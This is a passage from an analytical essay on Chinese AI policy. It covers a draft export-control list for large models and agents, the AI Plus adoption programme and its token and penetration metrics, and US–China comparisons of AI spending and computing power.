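- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The compute test would probably catch few Chinese models for now. Luong's estimate for Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10^25 operations, is about a seventh of the threshold. A larger model could stay below it too. Suppose that a model with 2.4 trillion parameters uses one in 18 of them for each token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, or about 133 billion. At six operations per active parameter per token, its developer would reach the threshold after

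10^26 / (6 × 1.33 × 10^11) ≈ 1.25 × 10^14 tokens.

That is 125 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as V3 trained on. (The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal.)

The parameter test is much easier to meet because it counts every parameter, used or not. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, exceeds the threshold. Kimi K3 probably does too, since its 1.56 terabytes of weights would amount to about three trillion parameters if Moonshot stores most of them as 4-bit numbers. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, with 750 billion, is well below the threshold, although Z.ai compares it with much larger models. As smaller models become more capable, the parameter test will become a worse guide to what a model can do.

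The ranking test would deal with that problem, but rankings differ from one another and change over time. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July, but by December, 虎嗅网 reported, every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten. A developer that publishes a model's weights on the day it announces the model may also have no public ranking to consult. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before releasing the weights, which would at least have allowed time to check its ranking.

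The draft rules would cover some models because of their training data, regardless of size. The ministries would restrict exports of models trained on "important data" and offered as a service, and ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Advanced agents would need an export licence if they met thresholds that include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools. Exports would be banned if an agent system reached the required performance and was mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

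The ban also covers AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, while AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities would need a licence. It isn't obvious how the rules would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now want clearer instructions on how to apply it.

### How the draft would treat Qwen3.8-Max and its successor

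The ministry mainly considers whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xinhua reports that the controls on model exports do not cover using a restricted model to serve foreign customers through an API (a connection that lets their software call the model), a website or an app. They also do not cover installing a lightweight version on a customer's own device. Technology already public through open release or academic papers is exempt as well.

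A new open release counts as an export, but it qualifies for an automatic licence. The ministry says this will in practice let companies export as soon as they file. The same treatment applies to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, and to some joint research with foreign partners.

Suppose, then, that Alibaba trains a successor to Qwen3.8-Max with the same 2.4 trillion parameters, using no core or important data:

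| What Alibaba does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves the published weights of Qwen3.8-Max online | Exempt, because they are already public |
| Publishes the successor's weights | Automatic licence |
| Sells foreigners access to the successor through an API or app | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Installs the successor on its own cloud abroad | Licence required, but an automatic one may be available |
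| Installs the successor on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

The exemption for Qwen3.8-Max presumably covers only what Alibaba has published. If Alibaba wanted to install the fuller paid version at a foreign bank, it would probably have to apply for a licence.

In the last row, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install the successor privately for one customer in Singapore, but only an automatic one to release the weights publicly. It could also publish the model first and let the customer download it. The rules are therefore strictest for companies that keep a model closed and want to sell copies of it, which would be an unlikely design if the government were trying to stop open release.

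Members of WAICO, China's new international AI body, would get easier terms. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports they need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Though vague, this promise to favor members is in some tension with 玉渊谭天's claim that the United States sorts countries into camps while China regulates only the act of exporting.

### Safety, leverage or a reply to Washington

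The ministry presents the draft largely as a safety measure. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malware against infrastructure and government systems, and said that AI must stay under human control. The concern is probably real. Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing by showing how much a frontier model could help attackers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Mythos also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) had already described a government torn in July between support for wide release and concern about the dangers of stronger models.

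Safety explains the ban on malware tools well, but not the automatic licences. Once Alibaba publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it, whereas Alibaba can monitor an API and cut off users. A government worried mainly about misuse would scrutinise open releases most closely. Safety also isn't an obvious reason to include 12 solar technologies in the same announcement, although the ministry cites their use in spacecraft and defence.

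The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of models but "is making clear that it can", which would make the draft a bargaining tool. The timing fits that reading, since China and the United States had set up a dialogue on advanced AI only the month before, and the commerce ministry had just threatened countermeasures over the American accusations of distillation. A threat to cut off supply would also worry the American start-ups that use Chinese models.

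Withholding new models looks like rather weak leverage over Washington, though. Users could keep running the Chinese models they already have, and parts of the American industry might welcome the move because OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their cheapest competition.

Others see the draft as an answer to American controls. On June 12 the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos or Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted "a similar function". The ministry says it drew on international practice. The draft's compute threshold is the same one the Biden administration chose in January 2025 for a rule on exporting model weights. That rule also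 exempted published weights, and the Trump administration later dropped it.

The draft doesn't look like simple retaliation. FDD reports that Washington had removed the controls on Anthropic's models by July 9, and the Chinese ministries kept working on the draft for another three months. 玉渊谭天 says that this work began in the first half of 2026, so it may have started before or after the June letter. The Chinese draft also doesn't restrict access through an API, whereas the American letter restricted both access to the models and transfers of them.

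Trivium's explanation accounts for most of this. If Beijing wanted the power to stop an export but hadn't yet decided when to use it, it would write broad tests and then approve most cases. It could later use that power for safety or bargaining. The ministry says that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country, and that companies will still be able to export the great majority of AI technologies freely. The ministries have revised the list several times since 2001, but the first size limit on AI models is hard to call routine.

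### Whether China will end open release

The October draft is milder than the July reports suggested. It contains no plan to keep the best models in China, no new penalties for leaks and no general limit on who may fund a start-up. This may be partly due to the companies' influence. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, and the lawyers told 玉渊谭天 that officials had adopted many of the companies' suggestions and kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed.

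Still, an automatic licence is less secure than an exemption. Under an exemption the ministry has no decision to make, but under a licensing system it could start questioning or delaying applications, perhaps without changing the list. The ministry also says it will keep adjusting the list, though the example it gives is removing technology that is no longer advanced. Asia Society thinks the consensus in favour of open weights may be less durable than Chinese developers believe. Gradient Flow doubted in July that Chinese open models were about to disappear, but advised against taking future releases for granted.

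Webster, writing two months before the draft, finds it more plausible that Beijing would refuse a release because a model's hacking ability could threaten Chinese interests. That hadn't happened by August, and Kimi K3's weak results in the security tests help explain why. Webster mostly dismisses the common idea that the Communist Party will come to fear dissidents using open models. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would have to get past the platforms' identity checks and surveillance.

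The ranking test could also make the rules stricter without an amendment. While Chinese models trail badly, few of them reach the top ten, and a smaller one like GLM-5.4 can be exported without a licence. If they catch up, more of them will need one. We would expect roughly this pattern if China were trying to overtake, although the draft only makes it possible. GLM-5.5 may be an early test, because at three trillion parameters it would need a licence on size alone if the draft were in force. A quick approval for its open release would suggest that the licences are automatic in practice.

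### Guarding technology worth taking

China used to worry mainly about acquiring foreign technology. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that it now exports technology as well as importing it, so it has to keep what they call core technologies from leaving the country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presents the draft revision as a sign of China's resolve to protect these technologies. The state owns both newspapers, so their coverage is useful evidence of how officials want people to see the technology but poor evidence of how good it is.

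The draft itself supports the same conclusion. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the list when they are "not advanced", which implies that it considers the listed ones advanced. The draft also lists large models alongside solar manufacturing, which China dominates. But it covers models that rank in the world's top ten, and a country can have one of those without leading. Some entries are also weak evidence of China's rank, since a government would want to keep malware tools from spreading even if other countries had better ones.

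The newsletter China AI Dispatch wrote in July that controls of this kind would show the posture of "a supplier, not a laggard". It added that in the same week China was asking Nvidia to let top Chinese companies buy a limited batch of H200 chips to cover a domestic shortage. Chinese officials apparently thought the country's models were worth protecting even though its developers still needed American hardware to build the next ones. Such controls are hard to reconcile with concession, because a government content with second place would have little reason to write a rule based on the world's ten best models. They fit balancing more easily, since a country can value its models and want control over them without expecting to come first.

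## AI Plus: the state programme to spread AI through the economy

The Chinese government wants people to use AI models everywhere at home, while also wanting a say over which models leave the country. Its programme to spread their use, AI Plus, began as a phrase in the annual work report that Premier Li Qiang delivered in March 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment dates the launch to an economic conference that December and describes AI Plus in its first months as mostly a rallying signal (Singer, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, 2025). In August 2025, the State Council provided the detail in its "Opinions" on how to carry out the programme.

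The name recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 strategy that helped bring taxis, restaurants and shops online. AI was only the eleventh item in that strategy, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which published an English translation of the Opinions.

### Six areas, eight supports and three dates

In the Opinions, the State Council names six areas of action:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Models and open datasets for scientists, AI tools for product development |
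| Industry | AI in design, testing and production, farm robots and drones |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots, companion apps |
| Well-being | AI tutors, health assistants, care for the elderly, retraining for workers |
| Governance | Government services, safety inspections, disaster warnings |
| Global cooperation | Open-source sharing, help for poorer countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

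Eight supporting measures cover models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open source, talent, policy and law, and security. The programme aims to raise the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, it aims for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and society".

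China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The plan's box on AI Plus repeats the six areas but gives no percentages, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The planners also promise cheaper computing for small companies and say China will "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". AI appears 52 times in the plan, up from 11 in the previous one, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

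Analysts disagree about how ambitious this is. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. A Caixin commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), describes the tone as "remarkably subdued". Some of the caution comes from experience with data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build them, often with little regard for demand or the local power supply, and that planners now want to control where new ones go.

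### What the percentages count

The State Council's 90% target for 2030 refers to the adoption of devices, agents and applications, which is much narrower than integrating AI into 90% of the economy, as both Singer and The Star describe it. The devices include phones, cars and wearables with AI built in, so someone who buys a new phone might count towards the target without ever using its assistant.

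The State Council also does not say what the percentage is a share of. It could be people, households, companies or devices sold, and the United States Studies Centre in Sydney finds no guidance on how officials will measure it. Rebecca Arcesati of the German institute MERICS argues that the numbers are aspirations that show officials and companies where to direct their efforts (Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*).

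The unit officials choose makes a big difference. Geopolitechs assumes they mean people, and on that reading the first target is within reach. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). A year later it counted more than 700 million, or just over half the population, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). Another 18 months at that pace would bring the total to about 980 million by the end of 2027, or about 70% of the population.

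The 2030 target would be much harder to meet. Ninety per cent of the population is about 1.26 billion people, but only 1.125 billion used the internet at the end of 2025 (Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*, 2026).

### How a central target becomes action

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the programme. Ministries write plans for their own industries, and provinces and cities adapt them to local conditions. Singer calls the method a "proven playbook" from the internet boom, in which Beijing signals what it wants, local governments and private investors put up money, and many projects fail while some succeed.

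Procurement is one of the stronger tools. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. Officials would treat a Chinese bid of 100 yuan as 80, so it would beat a foreign bid of 90. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips also reportedly get subsidies that cut their power costs by up to half.

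Other measures reduce the cost of using AI. Beijing's city and district governments issue vouchers for computing power and data, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026). The three big state-owned telecom companies sell tokens much as they sell mobile data. One Beijing resident told Xinhua (*중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발*, 2026) that he pays China Mobile about 60 yuan ($9) a month for an AI agent and 50 million tokens.

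Officials want state-owned companies and government departments to adopt AI first, setting an example and opening their operations to AI suppliers (Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted*, 2025). A supplier that gets into a state mine or hospital gains a customer and a place to find problems with its product. But Arcesati describes these organisations as rigid and "not-so-tech-savvy", so the government may be relying on some of the slowest adopters to go first.

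The state also supplies data and money. According to *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (Chen, 2026), China had built more than 126,000 "high-quality" datasets by August 2026, up from 35,000 in June 2025 (TechNode, 2025). These totals don't show how many of the datasets are used. The State Council wants more "patient" capital and better rules for judging state investments. Without better rules, an official who loses public money on a start-up may take the blame. Banks are also lending more. Triolo puts their loans to small and medium-sized technology companies at 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

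### Software, from Beijing to Jinan

The software industry, which had revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025, is an example of how these layers fit together. In the Opinions, the State Council asked for breakthroughs in industrial software, which engineers use to design products and run factories, and told software companies to rebuild their products around AI. About a year later, in September 2026, the industry ministry issued an "AI Plus Software" plan. By 2028 the ministry wants 100 flagship agents and AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies, according to ChinaTechNews's *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

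The ministry encourages software companies to partner with customers in industries such as manufacturing and finance, then offer smaller businesses cheap, simple versions of what works. Its officials explained the plan in the People's Daily article *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026).

At the local level, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a national pilot base for industrial software in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province. It is one of more than 30 such bases for AI applications across the country (Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026). The base's engineers will work on software for design, production control and business management, and will set up 20 demonstration projects for others to copy. Shang Guangyong, the base's technical lead, wants to take Chinese industrial software from "usable" to "easy to use and intelligent".

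Almost all of these numbers are goals. More than 15 months after the Opinions, the software programme consists mainly of a ministry plan and a base still under construction. That isn't especially slow for industrial policy, but the first national target is for 2027.

### How much people and companies use AI

In December 2026 the NDRC put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%. Two months earlier, People's Daily had reported that just over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. The manufacturing figure covers companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The NDRC's figure has no published definition. It might cover only leading companies, or count a whole industry if some of its companies use AI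 at all. The 30% figure is more useful because it is at least clear which companies it covers.

Even that figure doesn't measure how deeply a company uses AI. The industry ministry also grades "smart factories", and by the summer of 2026 it had recognised 56,000 at the basic level, 9,000 at the advanced level, a little over 500 at the next level and 15 at the top. Most of these factories are therefore still far from what the ministry considers good practice.

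The research company QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps in May 2026, up 85% in a year (TechNode, 2026). It left out AI features built into phones and other apps, which probably explains much of the gap with CNNIC's 700 million. The average user opened these apps 93 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or about two minutes each time. In CNNIC's survey, 76% of users asked AI questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. A very large number of Chinese people now use generative AI habitually, but most of them don't yet seem to use it for much of their work.

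American figures are hard to compare with these. The US Census Bureau's business survey found in mid-2025 that slightly under 10% of companies had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. That is well below China's 30%, but the American figure is a year older and includes very small companies, which tend to adopt new technology later.

Chinese robotaxis had spread to more than 20 cities by March 2026, while American companies could operate commercially in six, according to Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California. She credits Chinese regulators, who set up test zones and adjusted the rules as they went. But Schaefer cites a Chinese state think tank's estimate that cloud use is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Cloud services are the easiest way for an ordinary company to access a large model, so China's lower use is a real handicap.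 Overall, the evidence doesn't show that either country is clearly ahead in using AI.

### What 140 trillion tokens a day are worth

Officials' preferred measure of progress is the number of tokens that models process each day. The National Data Administration counted 100 billion at the start of 2024, 30 trillion in June 2025 and 100 trillion at the end of that year. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports that the count reached 140 trillion in March 2026, and People's Daily puts it at more than 500 trillion for June. That would be over 350,000 tokens a day for every person in China.

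Most of the March total may have come from ByteDance, which disclosed in April that its Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day. Yang Wei of the business school CEIBS attributes this mainly to AI-generated video (Yang, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, 2026). A single video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million each, six million videos a day would use 120 trillion tokens, so token use could reach this level without any change in how factories operate.

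Agents also inflate the token count because they keep rereading the same material as they work (TechNode, *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026). This may partly explain the jump between March and June, although officials may also have changed what they count.

Electricity use gives a rough check on the growth in tokens. Internet data services used over 40% more power in 2026 up to September than in the same period a year earlier, according to the China Electricity Council, while token use grew about 17-fold between June 2025 and June 2026. The two figures needn't match, because data centres do plenty of other work and models and chips have become more efficient. But the gap is a good reason not to treat growth in tokens as growth in useful work.

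Yang's American figures are much smaller. Google's Gemini processed about 14 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, and OpenAI about 8.6 trillion in October. But Google's figure covers only outside developers who pay for access through an API, and both figures are months older than the Chinese total. The "overtaking" in Yang's title refers to use of Chinese and American models on OpenRouter, where many users are foreign developers, not to how much the two countries use AI.

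The measure will probably get worse as officials pay more attention to it. Yang cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, and describes shopping bots that use up tokens by haggling with one another. In September the city of Beijing announced a three-year plan for a "token economy" (Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy*, 2026). The city's first "token factory", a data centre that runs models for customers, can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day and has a target of 10 trillion (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens*, 2026). A local official with a target like that has good reason to welcome any use of tokens, even a wasteful one.

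### Why spreading a technology might matter more than inventing it

The best argument for China's approach comes from Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who disputes Anthropic's assumptions about the race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and can be used in nearly every industry. He argues that most of the gains from such a technology come over decades, as it spreads through the economy, so the country that spreads it most widely gains the most, even if others invented it. The common view is instead that a country rises by dominating the new industries the technology creates.

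His cases include two countries that led in new industries but did not become the leading economic power. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the foremost industrial power by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses put computers to use more widely, and Japan never did overtake it. Ding thinks the winners succeeded because their schools, universities and professional standards turned out large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs.

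In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding argues that people overrate China because they look at its inventions and its best companies, while its capacity to spread new technology is much weaker. He cites slow adoption of tools such as cloud computing and a shortage of universities that can train AI engineers to a good basic standard. Much of his evidence predates ChatGPT, but the cloud figures suggest that part of the problem remains. Ben Murphy of CSET adds in the DigiChina forum that a larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States comes from state universities and institutes, which are far from the companies that could use the results.

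AI Plus includes much of what Ding would recommend, such as wider training, common standards and shared platforms for each industry, but its timetable fits his theory badly. If a general-purpose technology takes decades to change an economy, high adoption in 2027 will show little about who benefits in the end. Officials in a hurry may also choose whatever raises adoption figures fastest.

The theory may also apply less well to AI than to electricity. A better dynamo didn't help engineers design the next one, but if automated AI research starts to compound, the leader could pull far ahead before the slow gains from diffusion arrive. Agents might also do much of the adapting that once required trained engineers, in which case China's shortage of engineers would matter less and the quality of its agents would matter more. Ding expects slower progress than Anthropic does, and his theory is most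 useful if he is right about that.

### Whether China can meet the targets

Singer argued in September 2025 that China would miss its targets for lack of money. When Internet Plus began, investors were starting an average of 238 venture capital funds a year in China. In early 2025, by contrast, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier, and in the second quarter it was $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade.

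Singer thinks AI needs this money more than the internet did. Mobile payments already worked when investors paid to spread them, but a hospital may need months or years to fit AI into its procedures and existing systems and to meet legal requirements. Without investors willing to wait, most projects would stall. Slow growth and local government debt would keep the state from providing the money instead.

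Since then, a good deal of money has come from sources other than venture capital. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public, and some banks aim to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, and Tencent nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter of 2026, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). Singer was right about venture capital but seems to have underestimated these sources.

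This answers only part of his argument, because Alibaba's extra spending went largely into cloud computing and data centres. That spending makes AI cheaper to run but doesn't pay hospital staff to reorganise their work. BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that China's AI industry earns little profit, so these companies may not be able to subsidise their customers for long.

A better reply is that the work has become easier since Singer wrote. DeepSeek has cut the API price of V4 Pro by three-quarters, and agents can now handle tasks that once needed custom software. This should help most in offices and programming, and less in hospitals, where the hard parts are often legal and organisational. Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and warns against rushing it into schools and hospitals.

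China could also officially meet its targets without proving Singer wrong. The NDRC already puts penetration in key industries above 80%, and because penetration has no agreed definition, officials could announce 90% in 2030 whatever had happened in the average workplace. Arcesati suggests productivity per worker in each industry as a better test. So far, the evidence for productivity gains is mostly anecdotal. Xinhua quotes claims that AI product inspection is more than six times as efficient as human inspection, and that AI has cut early drug development by 40%. Both claims may be true, but they come from places where AI worked well.

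### A concession or another route to the lead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has similar aims to AI Plus, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition and promote its development as well as its wide use, so China's push for adoption is little evidence that it has given up competing. The main difference Chorzempa sees is that Beijing gives the state a much larger role.

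The NDRC's explanation from August 2025 sounds more like a hedge than a concession. An official said that AI Plus allows "the certainty of AI applications to offset uncertainties in technology and external environments". China can't be sure of getting the best chips or making the next breakthrough, but it can be fairly sure that a cheap, competent model will be useful in a factory. This is a practical form of internal balancing, particularly when the state also favours domestic suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing didn't really have the option of buying the leader's products, as a country that had conceded might have done.

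Some officials are openly more ambitious. Wang Weiwei of the industry ministry called AI a historic chance for China's software industry to "change lanes and overtake", a Chinese expression for beating a leader by switching to a new technology. Wang was talking about software, though, not general-purpose models. Researchers quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) also noticed more confidence in the five-year plan than in the previous one, written when policymakers mainly worried about falling too far behind.

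The NDRC hopes that wide use will also improve the models, with user demand driving breakthroughs. So far there is more evidence that better models lead to wider use. Zhou Zhifeng of the investment firm Qiming told Xinhua that coding and agent work now use tokens on a completely different scale from the chatbots of the previous two or three years, and this kind of use became possible only once the models were good enough. If people use AI more because the models are better, even a government that cared only about diffusion would need its developers to stay close to the frontier.

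## Whether China is trying to build the most advanced AI

Chinese developers would want to stay near the frontier even if nobody in China cared about coming first, so their closeness to it is weak evidence of who is aiming for the lead. The stated goals of leaders and founders, and their spending on those goals, are more direct evidence. Both are hard to interpret, because ambitions are easy to announce and chip limits hold spending down. A country that would take the lead if it had the means has not given up on leading, even if it never succeeds.

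### What Xi and the planners have asked for

The boldest and oldest official goal dates from 2017, when the State Council set out to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030 (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Its drafters wrote it before large language models existed, though it is often cited as proof of a race to AGI. They also wanted AI in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the armed forces, according to Luong. China could become the main centre of innovation in that sense while another country had the best general-purpose model. Still, the State Council clearly did not intend China to settle for second place.

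Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo on April 25, 2025, are among what ChinaTalk calls his "precious few" direct statements on AI. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the summary that state media published. Xi said that to "win superiority in the field of AI" China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and had to master advanced chips and basic software. He told officials to "face disparities head-on", an admission that China was behind, and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". The summary doesn't mention AGI. Xi apparently wants China to lead in AI as a whole, and having the best model is at most one part of that.

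The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, calling for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's analysis, considers this the plan's most novel addition on AI, since the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023. The translation problem that Luong describes applies here too. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, an online discussion, one participant objects that the same Chinese phrase has been in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose" AI. However, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, used the stronger term "artificial general intelligence".

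The wording around the phrase, "exploring pathways", sets no date or method, and the planners ask for industry-specific models alongside general ones. The numerical targets that officials publicise are for adoption under AI Plus and for more than 10 trillion yuan of AI-related output by 2030. Officials whose promotion depends on these targets have little reason to care whether the world's best model is Chinese.

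Xi also sounds more competitive when his audience is Chinese than when it is foreign. In July 2026 he spoke to foreign guests in Shanghai, and Xinhua published the text as *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*. He praised AI Plus, insisted on human control, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He didn't mention general AI. Three days earlier, the People's Daily website had reminded Chinese readers of his view that AI is an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. This difference is a reason not to read much into the mild tone of the Shanghai speech.

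### What the founders say they want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been the most explicit about the difference between following and leading. In a July 2024 interview, half a year before R1 made the company famous, he said the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever. He also said, in a remark that TIME quotes, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang was unusually free to think this way because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and had no outside investors pressing for a product.

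Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, the ultimate goal. His speech was also good advertising, since he predicted that everyone would soon need far more computing power, which Alibaba sells. But it was more than a sales pitch, because the company raised its investment by nearly half in the year to March 2026.

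For other companies, actions are better evidence of their aims than slogans. Moonshot built a model that ranked third in the world in July, and Z.ai is working on one with three trillion parameters. A company that only wanted to sell useful software to Chinese factories would need neither. ByteDance has been the quietest of the large developers, but it may now be spending the most. MiniMax promised in December to narrow the gap but not to close it, which is probably typical of what these companies expect in the near term, given their limited supply of chips.

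### Spending and computing power compared

Luong compares four American companies' capital spending in 2025 with that of China's major cloud providers but leaves out ByteDance. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Aesop Academy (2026), ByteDance spent roughly $25 billion in 2025 and was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, mostly from its own profits. The four American companies have announced $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the Chinese cloud providers' spending to stay flat.

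The gap in computing power is similar. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of the year.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
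| Capital spending, 2025 | at least $350bn | under $40bn | about 9 to 1 |
| The same, with ByteDance | at least $350bn | under $65bn | over 5 to 1 |
| The same, by the highest Chinese estimate | at least $350bn | $98bn | 3.6 to 1 |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $650bn | up to $110bn | about 6 to 1 |
| Largest training run in Luong's comparison, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 operations | 1.5 × 10^25 operations | 33 to 1 |
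| National computing capacity, 2026 | | | about 7 to 1 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic against ByteDance's main AI team, end of 2026 | 1.8m B300s | about 360,000 B300s | 5 to 1 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic against DeepSeek, end of 2026 | 1.8m B300s | under 50,000 B300s | over 36 to 1 |

The Chinese figure for 2026 combines the $70 billion ByteDance was considering with $40 billion for the cloud providers, which assumes their spending stays flat. Alibaba and Tencent have both raised their spending, so the true ratio is probably somewhat below six to one, although ByteDance may spend less than $70 billion. With ByteDance included, the ratio barely changed between the two years, but the difference in dollars nearly doubled, from about $285 billion to $540 billion. These sums include ordinary cloud computing and the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what either side spends on building frontier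 models.

The start-ups are in a much weaker position than ByteDance. MiniMax raised $619 million in its share sale, while *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (谢, 2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, puts Anthropic's valuation at about a trillion dollars. Wang adds that American developers earn far more revenue, which helps them attract engineers from around the world, including Chinese researchers who want higher pay and more chips.

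### What a serious attempt would cost

谢 estimates that Anthropic's Mythos cost $10 billion to train and that it has 10 trillion parameters and learned from 300 trillion tokens. These figures are unconfirmed, but a rough calculation can show whether they are plausible. If Mythos uses one in 18 of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, its initial training took

6 × (10^13 / 18) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^27 operations,

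or about 300 times as many as V3's. At V3's speed and its assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, this comes to 850 million chip-hours and $1.7 billion. Reinforcement learning, failed experiments and a design that uses more of its parameters could explain much of the remaining $8.3 billion, or 谢's estimate could simply be too high.

Even the lower figure is more than eight times the $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues give as the cost of a frontier open-weight model. All the money MiniMax raised in its share sale would cover about a third of that lower figure. ByteDance could afford even the higher figure, since it made about $50 billion in profit in 2025.

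A developer would need about 290,000 chips as fast as the ones DeepSeek used to finish the same run in four months. ByteDance's main AI team is on course to have more and faster chips than that, so it could probably train a model of this size if it diverted most of them from other work. DeepSeek would need much longer. But ByteDance would then have matched the size of a model that Anthropic already had in the first half of 2026. To lead, it would also have to find the next advance before rivals with five times its computing power, and pay for failed experiments.

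Matching the American companies' capital spending would take an extra $540 billion, which is between 2% and 3% of China's annual output. A government could find that much money for something it considered essential, but it couldn't spend all of it on advanced chips while American export controls lasted.

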